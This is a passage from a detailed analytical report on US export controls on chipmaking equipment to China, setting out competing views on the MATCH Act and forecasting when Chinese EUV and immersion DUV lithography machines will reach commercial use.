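To close them, McGuire would ban selling anyone in China a machine that handles 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Most fabs at 90 nm and below also use that size, so the ban would slow China's production of older chips too, which McGuire counts as a benefit. The Bureau of Industry and Security would suspend its exemption for 33 allied countries until each had matched the American rules. It would also require a licence for foreign engineers who service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, because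 McGuire thinks those fabs have probably obtained some of their equipment illegally. McGuire would even make every fab in the world choose between American and Chinese tools.

The MATCH Act's bipartisan sponsors want part of this. As introduced, their bill gave allied governments 150 days to match American controls before the United States could apply its own rules to their companies. Some companies fear for their Chinese sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway, according to IO+.

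By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had softened one provision, so that foreign companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

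McGuire helped develop US export controls while in government, and so has a professional stake in them. The MATCH Act would also help American toolmakers. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organisations that American firms could not supply, according to a congressional investigation that McGuire cites.

A Chinese fab that made 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese machines before about 2035 would refute this answer. Progress on imported machines would be weaker evidence, because McGuire can attribute it to loopholes. McGuire also told ChinaTalk that it would be "a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand for AI computing with Chinese chips. A technology that avoided the usual machines would also refute this answer, and McGuire agreed on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* podcast that the strategy assumes no such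 shortcut is coming. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* mentions one candidate, a transistor from Peking University that its inventors say runs 40% faster than TSMC's 3 nm devices. The transistor is still a laboratory result, a long way from a chip with billions of transistors.

### The controls buy time but cannot stop China

Allen's technical forecast is close to McGuire's. He expects that without EUV machines, Huawei and SMIC will remain at 7 nm, or perhaps a flawed 5 nm process, for many years, and he thinks the controls will hurt China more as American companies move to newer nodes. But he differs from McGuire on what the controls can achieve, concluding in his CSIS paper that they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to smuggle AI chips and to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC.

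McGuire stresses the number of machines China has to master. Allen focuses on the many ways Chinese companies can get technology, which Washington has to block. They can smuggle goods, buy them before a ban takes effect, or move machines from a fab that is allowed to have them to one that isn't. They can also hire engineers from foreign toolmakers, take foreign products apart, steal designs, and develop technology themselves. A few of these methods may be enough to keep the industry advancing.

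Slow government makes this easier. News of a planned American ban on high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, but the rule was not issued until December. By then Huawei had bought enough for at least a year's production, according to Allen's industry sources. In early 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports that have both civilian and military uses.

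Allen still supports controls, and thinks they should be judged against what China would have done without them. Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, and Allen thinks China might already lead in AI if there had been none. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His remark is good evidence that the controls on finished chips slowed at least one strong competitor, though it doesn't show how much the controls on machines have added.

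If China will eventually make cutting-edge chips, the value of the controls depends on what the United States does in the meantime. Allen wants American companies to use the time to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, and then turn that into a more lasting advantage. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, who wrote the other CSIS paper, want the United States to use it to build up its chip research, engineering workforce and factories. They call the controls a "short-term palliative" and think that no export policy can substitute for a stronger industry at home.

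Allen's plan works only if AGI arrives before Chinese chips catch up and being first brings a lasting advantage. The other plan needs Congress to keep funding research for many years.

Allen also writes that the United States cannot expect a lead of more than a year or two in AI models, even with extremely aggressive controls. Allen expects China to take much longer to match TSMC.

On this view, Washington should think its rules through before announcing them and then enforce them more strictly. Allen thinks the worst choice is aggressive regulation with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because it has nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and few of the benefits. The bureau would get more money, better data systems and help from the intelligence agencies, which did similar work in the Cold War. Shivakumar and colleagues are more hopeful about controlling machines than chips, because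 chips are small and easy to hide, while machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain without the supplier.

CSIS states that no sponsor paid directly for Allen's paper. The paper's sourcing is a bigger concern than its funding, because much of its evidence comes from unnamed people in industry and government who may have their own reasons for talking. Howell, who co-wrote the other paper, is a trade lawyer specialising in semiconductors, and chip companies would gain from the public spending that paper recommends.

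"Delay" is hard to refute without a date, because it fits almost any outcome between complete success and no effect. Allen takes seriously a target of 2028. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by that year. If China misses that target badly and is still at 7 nm in the mid-2030s, there will be little practical difference between delaying it and stopping it, and McGuire will have been closer to the truth. Allen would also be wrong if the controls turned out not to have set Chinese fabs back. Nobody can observe how those fabs would have done without controls, so the best available test is whether Chinese progress slowed in the years after each new rule.

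### The controls speed China up

ITIF, Brookings, ASML and Nvidia all argue, in different forms, that strict controls help the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese fab that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try a Chinese one. If the foreign machine is no longer for sale, the Chinese toolmaker gains a customer, money for research and a working factory where it can find its mistakes. The foreign toolmaker loses sales that would have helped pay for its next machine.

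CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* judges that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products, though they have also disrupted China's access to the most advanced tools. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies there to buy domestic equipment even where it is worse. Lower quality may not matter much if the aim is to replace imports. As Shivakumar and colleagues point out, products that are nearly as good can still win customers, and the revenue pays for better ones.

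In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, ITIF president Castro (2026) argues that uncertainty has the same effect as a ban. No company can build a large business on technology that may disappear with the next change of rules or administration, Castro reasons, so Chinese firms have chosen suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. Castro concedes that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to accept less capable technology, but does not count a delay as a success if it produces a stronger competitor in the long run.

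Much of this case is about finished AI chips rather than the machines that make them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the very best, so that Chinese companies have less incentive to develop their own. ITIF wants similar freedom for chip sales but supports the joint American, Dutch and Japanese controls on the most advanced machines. It compares the machines to a fishing rod and the chips to the fish, and considers the machines much easier to control. ITIF's position on machines is close to Allen's. It calls them a significant near-term chokepoint and accepts that China may find ways around it.

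Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters in October 2026 that stopping sales of immersion scanners "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. He also said that the MATCH Act would speed up that work.

Dassen's two claims are compatible, because a ban can slow China's chipmakers while it speeds up its toolmakers. Suppose China would have a good immersion scanner of its own in 2040 if it could keep importing them, and in 2034 if a ban stopped the imports. The ban would bring the Chinese machine forward by six years but leave Chinese fabs without new scanners until 2034. Someone who expects AI to decide the contest between the two countries within a few years might accept that trade, while someone who cares most about which companies lead the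 industry in 2050 probably would not. Evidence that the controls speed up Chinese toolmakers therefore does not by itself show that the controls are a mistake.

The policy advice is to keep the controls narrow and predictable. ITIF would protect the chokepoint in advanced machines and help American and allied companies find more customers in friendly countries, so they depend less on China. Dassen does not want Congress to pass the MATCH Act.

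Commercial interests are strongest among those who give this answer. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. Its engineers also work inside Chinese fabs, so Dassen has good information as well as a financial stake. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in the three months to October 2026, but the company has told investors to expect nothing more from there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described China as "very, very close" and as "nanoseconds behind" the United States. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the second claim was patently false, and blamed Washington for encouraging such talk, because companies that may sell only chips slightly better than China's best profit from exaggerating how good China's best is. ITIF's supporters include corporations, and Brookings says its funders are diverse.

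The claim about speed would fail if Chinese toolmakers had been growing just as fast before the controls, or if they gained ground equally in tools that no government restricts. China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. A government plan called for it in 2006, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that new restrictions would slow Beijing's timetable but not change its objective. Castro adds that Chinese agencies and industry groups have often resisted a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxed its rules. If they no longer want American suppliers, loosening the controls will not undo any acceleration the controls caused.

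The claim about research budgets would be wrong if foreign toolmakers kept raising their research spending as their Chinese sales fell. Demand outside China is strong at the moment. ASML says some customers are already interested in orders for 2029 and 2030, so other buyers could probably replace at least part of any sales it lost in China.

### Where the answers part

The three answers lead to different expectations on these points:

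- Chinese lithography machines. McGuire's case needs China to take a decade or more to match ASML's best. Allen also expects a long wait, but thinks that espionage is probably helping Huawei's engineers. Dassen thinks that tighter rules would shorten the wait.
- The machines China already has. McGuire believes that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Critics of the MATCH Act reply that Chinese engineers, if cut off, could take the scanners apart and copy them, IO+ reports.
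- Other tools. All sides agree that Chinese toolmakers are growing. They disagree about whether the controls caused the growth, and about whether it extends to the hardest tools.
- AI chips. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse, because demand for computing is rising faster than Chinese production. Castro replies that China has an enormous amount of computing power and leaves much of it unused.
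- Leaks. Allen treats smuggling and transfers between fabs as a main reason why controls can only delay China. McGuire thinks that bans covering the whole country would prevent most diversion of machines inside China, since no Chinese fab could legally buy them in the first place.
- The allies. McGuire and the MATCH Act's sponsors would pressure them into matching American rules. ITIF also wants their cooperation but puts more weight on giving them something in return, and CEPA thinks the bill starts any negotiation at a severe disadvantage.
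- Chinese retaliation. ChinaTalk introduces its interview with McGuire by crediting the United States with "escalation dominance", the ability to come out ahead at each step of a trade war. IO+ expects China to answer the bill, for example by limiting exports of critical raw materials further, and notes that foreign firms already risk heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they drop contracts to obey another country's sanctions.

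## How long China needs to build its own lithography machines

To make cutting-edge chips without ASML, China has to build an immersion DUV machine precise enough for 7 nm chips and an EUV machine for much more advanced ones. By late 2026, a Chinese company was producing immersion machines in small numbers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine that generated light but had not made any chips.

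McGuire's answer depends on the rest of this work taking a decade or more. The most detailed public forecast roughly supports that timeline. It has Chinese immersion machines capable of 7 nm in large-scale use around 2035 and Chinese EUV machines nearer 2040. Forecasters mostly agree about EUV but much less about immersion DUV, partly because they are predicting different things.

### How an EUV machine works

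The laser in an EUV machine hits each falling bead of tin twice. According to Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp*, the first pulse flattens the bead into a disc and the second turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma reaches 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and gives off EUV light in many directions. Because 50,000 beads fall every second, the laser has to make 100,000 hits a second on targets thinner than a human hair.

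Most of the laser's energy never becomes EUV light. A commercially viable source has to convert about 5.5% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. The laser must therefore supply at least

600 / 0.055 ≈ 10,900 watts.

In practice it supplies several tens of thousands, because the machine captures only part of the light.

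A curved mirror called the collector gathers as much of the EUV light as it can. It sits close to the exploding tin, and any tin that settles on it makes it reflect less. Engineers protect it with a flow of hydrogen, but the hydrogen causes other problems. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that controlling particles and managing the hydrogen inside these machines takes know-how built up over decades.

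More mirrors carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so after ten reflections the share left is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03,

or 3%. The source has to be powerful mainly to make up for this loss. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth. Hardwareluxx reports that a metre-wide mirror from Zeiss may have a roughness of at most 20 picometres, roughly a tenth of the width of a silicon atom. A bump much larger than that scatters light to the wrong place.

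The machine also has to pass wafers in and out of its vacuum without letting in air or dust. A speck of dust on the mask would print the same defect on every die. To prevent this, fabs can cover the mask with a pellicle, a membrane thin enough to let EUV light through and strong enough to withstand it.

The last difficulty is lining up each new layer with the ones below it, because the mask and the wafer sit on stages that move during the exposure. ASML's best immersion machines keep the alignment error, called overlay, to 2.5 nm while processing 330 wafers an hour. A slower stage is easier to keep accurate, but a fab with slower machines needs more of them to process the same number of wafers.

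Of these weaknesses, a weak light source is less serious than poor mirrors. The fab can compensate for weak light by exposing each wafer for longer, which lowers output but could still let a Chinese machine print a few good chips. Poor mirrors blur the image however long the exposure lasts, so a machine with them could not print good chips.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine could make EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and Chinese authorities did not comment.

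ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes. The Chinese team failed to match that size, then made its prototype many times larger to get more power. It now fills nearly a whole factory floor. The size matters little for an experiment but would be a serious drawback in a fab that needed dozens of them.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state research institute, fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, and one of Reuters' sources says this made the machine operational. But the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's, and the optics still need a lot of refinement.

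Former ASML engineers built the prototype partly from components of older ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. It is good evidence that a team in China can assemble an EUV system and make it run, but much weaker evidence that Chinese suppliers can make the parts.

The government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. Reuters notes that ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, 18 years before EUV-made chips went on sale.

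### Chinese light sources

Chinese groups have published more about light sources than about any other part of an EUV machine. The table compares their results with ASML's. An empty cell means the cited references give no figure.

| Developer | EUV power | Laser energy converted to EUV | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | about 600 W | about 5.5% needed commercially | In fabs |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | | Laboratory |
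| Lin Nan's group | | 3.42% | Laboratory |
| Langdao Silex | over 15 W | over 2% | Prototype shown in October 2026 |
| EUVIC Optics | | | Engineering prototype |

Lin Nan, who once headed light-source technology at ASML, leads a group that uses a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's machines. Producing 600 watts of EUV light would take at least 17,500 watts of laser power if 3.42% of that power were converted to EUV, compared with 10,900 watts at 5.5%. Unlike ASML, the Harbin group heats its tin with a laser-assisted electric discharge.

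Langdao Silex, a company that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2024, showed its prototype EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of the light source's components are Chinese. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷* gives its specifications as a 1,000-watt laser, up to 20,000 pulses a second, and more than 100 hours of continuous running.

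Fifteen watts is a fortieth of ASML's 600, and the real gap is probably wider. A 1,000-watt laser at 2% efficiency produces

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 watts

of EUV light at the plasma, before the collector loses any of it. Langdao's figure therefore looks like a measurement at the plasma, while ASML's is for light that the source delivers to the rest of the machine. Better efficiency alone would not close the gap. With the same laser, even 5.5% would give only 55 watts, so the company needs a far more powerful laser and a way to deal with the heat and debris that come with it. Its staff say commercial production is three to five years away. Its high-power model has so far passed only a proof of principle.

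EUVIC Optics, another start-up, raised about $7 million in November 2026, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). It uses solid-state lasers, wider nozzles that should clog less often, and a collector made of many small mirrors instead of one large one. Flowing hydrogen and a carbon-nanotube film protect the mirrors from tin. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. Both jobs need much less light than production does. These uses could give Chinese light-source makers paying customers and Chinese resist makers a light source to test with, years before any Chinese scanner is ready.

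There are good reasons to discount such announcements. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* argues that Chinese local governments, universities and firms exaggerate progress because good news brings them recognition and money from Beijing. Its example is Xizhi, a machine from Hangzhou that writes patterns with an electron beam. It can reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide, but it works point by point, which is far too slow for mass production. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn says the light-source announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

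Researchers at Tsinghua are working on a more radical alternative that would make EUV light with a particle accelerator. Tom's Hardware says it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. This could in principle avoid the tin and the debris, but it would still need good mirrors.

### The immersion DUV machine

China has been trying to build DUV machines since at least 2002, when the state backed a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), to do it. SMEE's early record is poor. It sold about $50 million worth of KrF machines, an older type of DUV using 248 nm light, and then dropped the product for lack of interest. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but sold almost none. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

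In November 2026, SMEE said that several of its dry machines had helped make more than 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers and were available for work over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. Global Times is a state newspaper and the figures are the company's own, but they are not implausible. A machine that processes 100 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year handles 800,000, so a dozen machines could reach the total in about a year. If the claim is true, Chinese fabs have begun to rely on domestic lithography for undemanding layers, which would give SMEE the production experience it has always lacked.

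The immersion machine comes mostly from a newer group. In 2025 SMIC began testing one from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, has since absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Aishengna had started production, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times).

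ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to expand capacity by 30% in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. If it uses all of that capacity, it will make about 170 in 2027. If Aishengna meets its own plan, its output would be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 12% in 2027.

The Chinese machine is said to print "28 nm-class" features in one exposure. That refers to the 28 nm node, since no immersion machine can print lines 28 nm wide in a single exposure. With multipatterning it could in theory reach the 7 nm node, and possibly 5 nm, but only if its overlay is good enough. Suppose a fab wants lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, and prints every second line in a separate exposure. If the second exposure lands 2.5 nm off, the gaps become 17.5 and 22.5 nm. If it lands 15 nm off, they become 5 and 35 nm, and some lines will probably touch. A KrF machine that the government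 ordered from SMEE in late 2025 has a specified overlay of 15 nm. KrF machines are an older type and do less demanding work, so Aishengna's machine should do much better, but nobody outside the project knows by how much.

It is also unclear how far the machines have progressed. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chipmakers had begun testing them. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the machines had yet to be delivered to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT and needed further testing. By early December there were no public figures for throughput, overlay or yield. JP Morgan analysts pointed out in July that a few machines prove little until they run reliably over thousands of wafers.

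Most of the Chinese machine's parts are made in China, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back production (TrendForce, 2026). If export controls banned the sale of the Japanese parts to China, they could stop the Chinese machine as well as the Dutch one. The laser may also be hard to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists create 'breakthrough' solid-state DUV laser light source for chipmaking tools* describes a Chinese laboratory laser that produces 193 nm light at 0.07 watts. Commercial machines use gas lasers of 100 to 120 watts, which are well over a thousand times as powerful.

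### What ASML's history implies

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate in June 2026, uses ASML's history to forecast when Chinese lithography machines will enter large-scale commercial use. It covers immersion machines for 7 nm chips and EUV machines for 5 nm chips or better. A single working machine or a few good chips would not count as large-scale commercial use.

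The forecast uses two methods. The industry method adds the time the world's chip industry took to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially to the year China started. The product method identifies which old ASML machine China's best one resembles, and adds the time ASML took to advance from there. Each method gives an early and a late date.

| Machine and method | Period in ASML's or the industry's history | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
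|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine (2011) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
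| EUV, industry, early | US-led EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | US-led EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 23 | Huawei's move into chipmaking tools (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

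The midpoint for DUV is about 2035 by either method. For EUV, it is 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method. The AI Futures Project presents these dates as a starting point to adjust, and says any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

The product method deserves more weight because the industry method depends on when China's DUV effort began, and there is no good way to choose that year. The industry method counts from SMEE's founding, but SMEE's original programme failed and had to start again in 2008. The choice of starting year changes the estimate by as much as the full width of the range.

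Even the product method depends on a judgement about which earlier ASML machine the Chinese prototype most resembles. ASML shipped its demonstration machines to customers between 2006 and 2008, whereas the Shenzhen prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first working prototype, built in 2001, the same calculation gives 2044 (2025 + 19). The comparison also relies only on ASML, which succeeded. Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never brought an EUV machine to market, and a new entrant may not either.

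The dates for immersion DUV may be too late. ASML improved its machines between 2007 and 2018 at the pace its customers asked for, and nobody was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2010, even with a capable enough scanner. SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, so it needs a Chinese scanner that can take over part of an existing process. Developing one should take less time than inventing the scanner and the process together.

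News since June has not changed the outlook much. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's machine to reach mass production in 2027 and to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008 or 2009. Aishengna started production about a year earlier than that forecast, but at only five machines a year.

### Whether China can go faster than ASML did

The forecast is easy to test against other assumptions, because a faster pace simply shortens the years added to 2025. At 1.5 times ASML's pace, the 12 to 14 years for EUV become

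12 / 1.5 = 8 and 14 / 1.5 ≈ 9.3,

which gives 2033 to 2034.

| Pace compared with ASML | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV | EUV for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| 1.5 times | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice | 2029–2030 | 2031–2032 |

Commercial EUV production by 2030 would take a pace of 2.4 to 2.8 times ASML's.

China's progress so far gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. The industry took 9 to 11 years to get from the 1997 consortium to ASML's demonstration machines. If the Shenzhen prototype is comparable to those machines, China's pace depends on when its effort began. Counting from 2015, China took ten years, about as long as the industry did. Counting from 2019, when Beijing began recruiting foreign-based chip experts in earnest, it took six years, which is 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Counting from 2021, it took four years, which is more than twice as fast.

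A pace of 1.5 is therefore plausible. But copying helps most at the start, because taking apart an old ASML machine shows an engineer how the parts fit together but not how to make a thousand wafers in a row come out the same.

China's clearest advantage is that it already knows which technologies work, which ASML had to find out by trying them. ASML tried xenon as the source of its plasma before settling on tin, for example, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also draw on decades of published research, the knowledge of former ASML staff, and any information gained through espionage.

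China's main chip investment fund also has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML had to persuade its suppliers that EUV would be profitable, but Chinese suppliers need less persuading because the state has made it a national goal. Demand is also stronger than it was for ASML, which sold tens of EUV machines a year early on. Chinese firms could want more than 100. However, money did not make SMEE's earlier machines good enough, and a polished mirror takes months to make regardless of how much the buyer pays.

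AI could speed things up as well. EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write, and better simulation could replace some experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks this could matter a lot but gives no estimate. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can't touch. Suppose half the time goes on design, software and analysis, and half on making parts and running physical tests. If AI makes the first half three times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes

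0.5 / 3 + 0.5 ≈ 0.67

of the original time, which is a pace of 1.5. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the pace would only double. AI would have to speed up the physical work too, for instance by running automated laboratories or getting more out of each experiment, to bring commercial EUV much before 2031.

The strongest reasons to expect slower progress concern the companies that supply the toolmaker and chipmakers with parts and materials. Zeiss and Trumpf were already among the world's best optics and laser companies before EUV development began. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state institutes and have little experience making a part thousands of times to the same standard. One late component can delay the whole machine. Photoresist is also a weak point for China.

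ASML also had better customers to learn from than China's toolmakers do. A TSMC manager described ASML's and TSMC's EUV engineers as "one team". When a wafer comes out wrong, engineers have to work out whether the scanner, the resist or an etching step caused the problem, and TSMC's engineers had more experience of this than SMIC's do. SMIC's low yields at advanced nodes make the diagnosis harder, because each bad chip has more possible causes. TrendForce (2025) considers getting this data from mass production, together with the supply chain, a bigger barrier than copying the equipment.

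Export controls stop SMIC from buying ASML's newer immersion scanners, and since the end of 2025 Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. As a result, Chinese lithography companies now have customers who will tolerate their mistakes. This supports Dassen's claim that restrictions speed up Chinese toolmakers, at least for immersion DUV. The support is weaker for EUV, because Chinese fabs have never been able to buy EUV machines.

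A pace of one to two times ASML's seems reasonable for China, which would put commercial EUV production between 2031 and 2039. The later half of that range is more likely, because China's advantages are greatest in building a prototype, and ASML spent most of its time on the work after that.

### What other forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of Chinese lithography differ by more than a decade, in large part because forecasters are predicting the dates of different milestones.

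Analysts at the bank UBS compared Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's, and concluded in September 2026 that China was about where ASML stood in 2004. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, they expect high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years and no viable EUV machine within a decade. ASML first mass-produced EUV machines about 15 years after 2004, so at the same pace China would do so around 2041. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress on a secret project, because engineers working under false names in Shenzhen may not be publishing their best ideas, while university groups have an incentive to file as many patents as they can. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites both the UBS forecast and a report in The Information that China has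 a concrete production plan for its immersion machines.

Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about China. In a March 2026 podcast interview, Patel said China would "for sure" have fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030, and guessed at around 100 a year, but called the number a shot in the dark. Patel also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many, because it would still have to get through "production hell". ASML took five to seven years to go from working laboratory machines to mass production in a fab. If China took as long, starting in 2030, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's early dates.

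Ahn told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that China could manage a one-off demonstration of an EUV machine, but was unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within a decade. Ahn remained sceptical despite the Langdao light source, telling Jo in October that China had announced a DUV machine to great excitement a few years earlier, but there was still no word of its use in mass production.

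Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), a question on the forecasting site, had a much earlier crowd estimate of April 2028. But the question is about a "fully functional" machine, and the AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might meet that test many years before commercial machines exist.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
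|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, as reported by Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, as reported by Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Metaculus | A "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine | April 2028 |
| Dylan Patel | Working EUV machines, but few of them | 2030 |
| Ahn, in The Korea Herald | EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
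| UBS, as reported by TNW | Viable EUV machine | Not before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV in large-scale use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |
| Dylan Patel | Fully Chinese DUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, as reported by TNW | High-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion DUV in large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 |

The EUV forecasts are broadly consistent with one another. China may print a working chip on its prototype around 2030, and few of these forecasters expect volume production before the mid-2030s. A Chinese EUV chip in 2028 or 2030 would be a real achievement, but most of these forecasts already allow for one. If it appears, commentators will probably treat it as proof that the controls have failed, as they did with Huawei's 7 nm phone chip in 2023.

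RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared predictions by an expert panel and an online crowd of whether China would produce advanced lithography equipment by 2026 and by 2030. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise them. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. Only the 2026 predictions can have been checked so far, and predicting no breakthrough within a year or two was fairly safe, so the result is little help in judging forecasts for the 2030s.

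The forecasts for immersion DUV are harder to reconcile. UBS expects Chinese machines in volume several years before the AI Futures Project does. Both could be right if China builds dozens of immersion machines a year by 2030 that are precise enough for 28 nm chips, but needs a few more years to improve their overlay enough for 7 nm. Patel's forecast is less consistent with the Japanese parts in the current machine, since a "fully Chinese" machine would need replacements for lenses and stages that Chinese companies still buy abroad.

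McGuire's estimate of a decade looks considerably safer for EUV lithography than for immersion DUV. Volume production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines before 2035 would refute it. The AI Futures Project's midpoint for immersion DUV is almost exactly 2035, and China would beat that date if it moved only slightly faster than ASML did. A Chinese scanner alone would not refute the estimate, though, because volume production would also need Chinese versions of the other machines.

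## How far China can get with the lithography machines it has

Until Chinese lithography machines are good enough, China's most advanced chips depend on the immersion DUV machines its fabs have bought from ASML. SMIC uses them to make chips about as dense as those from TSMC's N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm process, but it probably loses more than half of its large AI dies to defects. One or two more generations look possible on the same machines, at a steeply rising cost. China also owns far more of these machines than its current 7 nm output seems to need, so something other than the number of machines is limiting that output.

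### How multipatterning works

A single immersion exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps. The pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is then about 80 nm. Multipatterning produces a smaller pitch than one exposure can.

The simplest way to place lines closer together than one exposure allows is to repeat the exposure and the etching. The fab prints every second line and etches those lines into a hard layer under the resist. It then applies fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. Two exposures at an 80 nm pitch combine into one pattern at a 40 nm pitch. With three or four exposures, each one has to line up with all the others.

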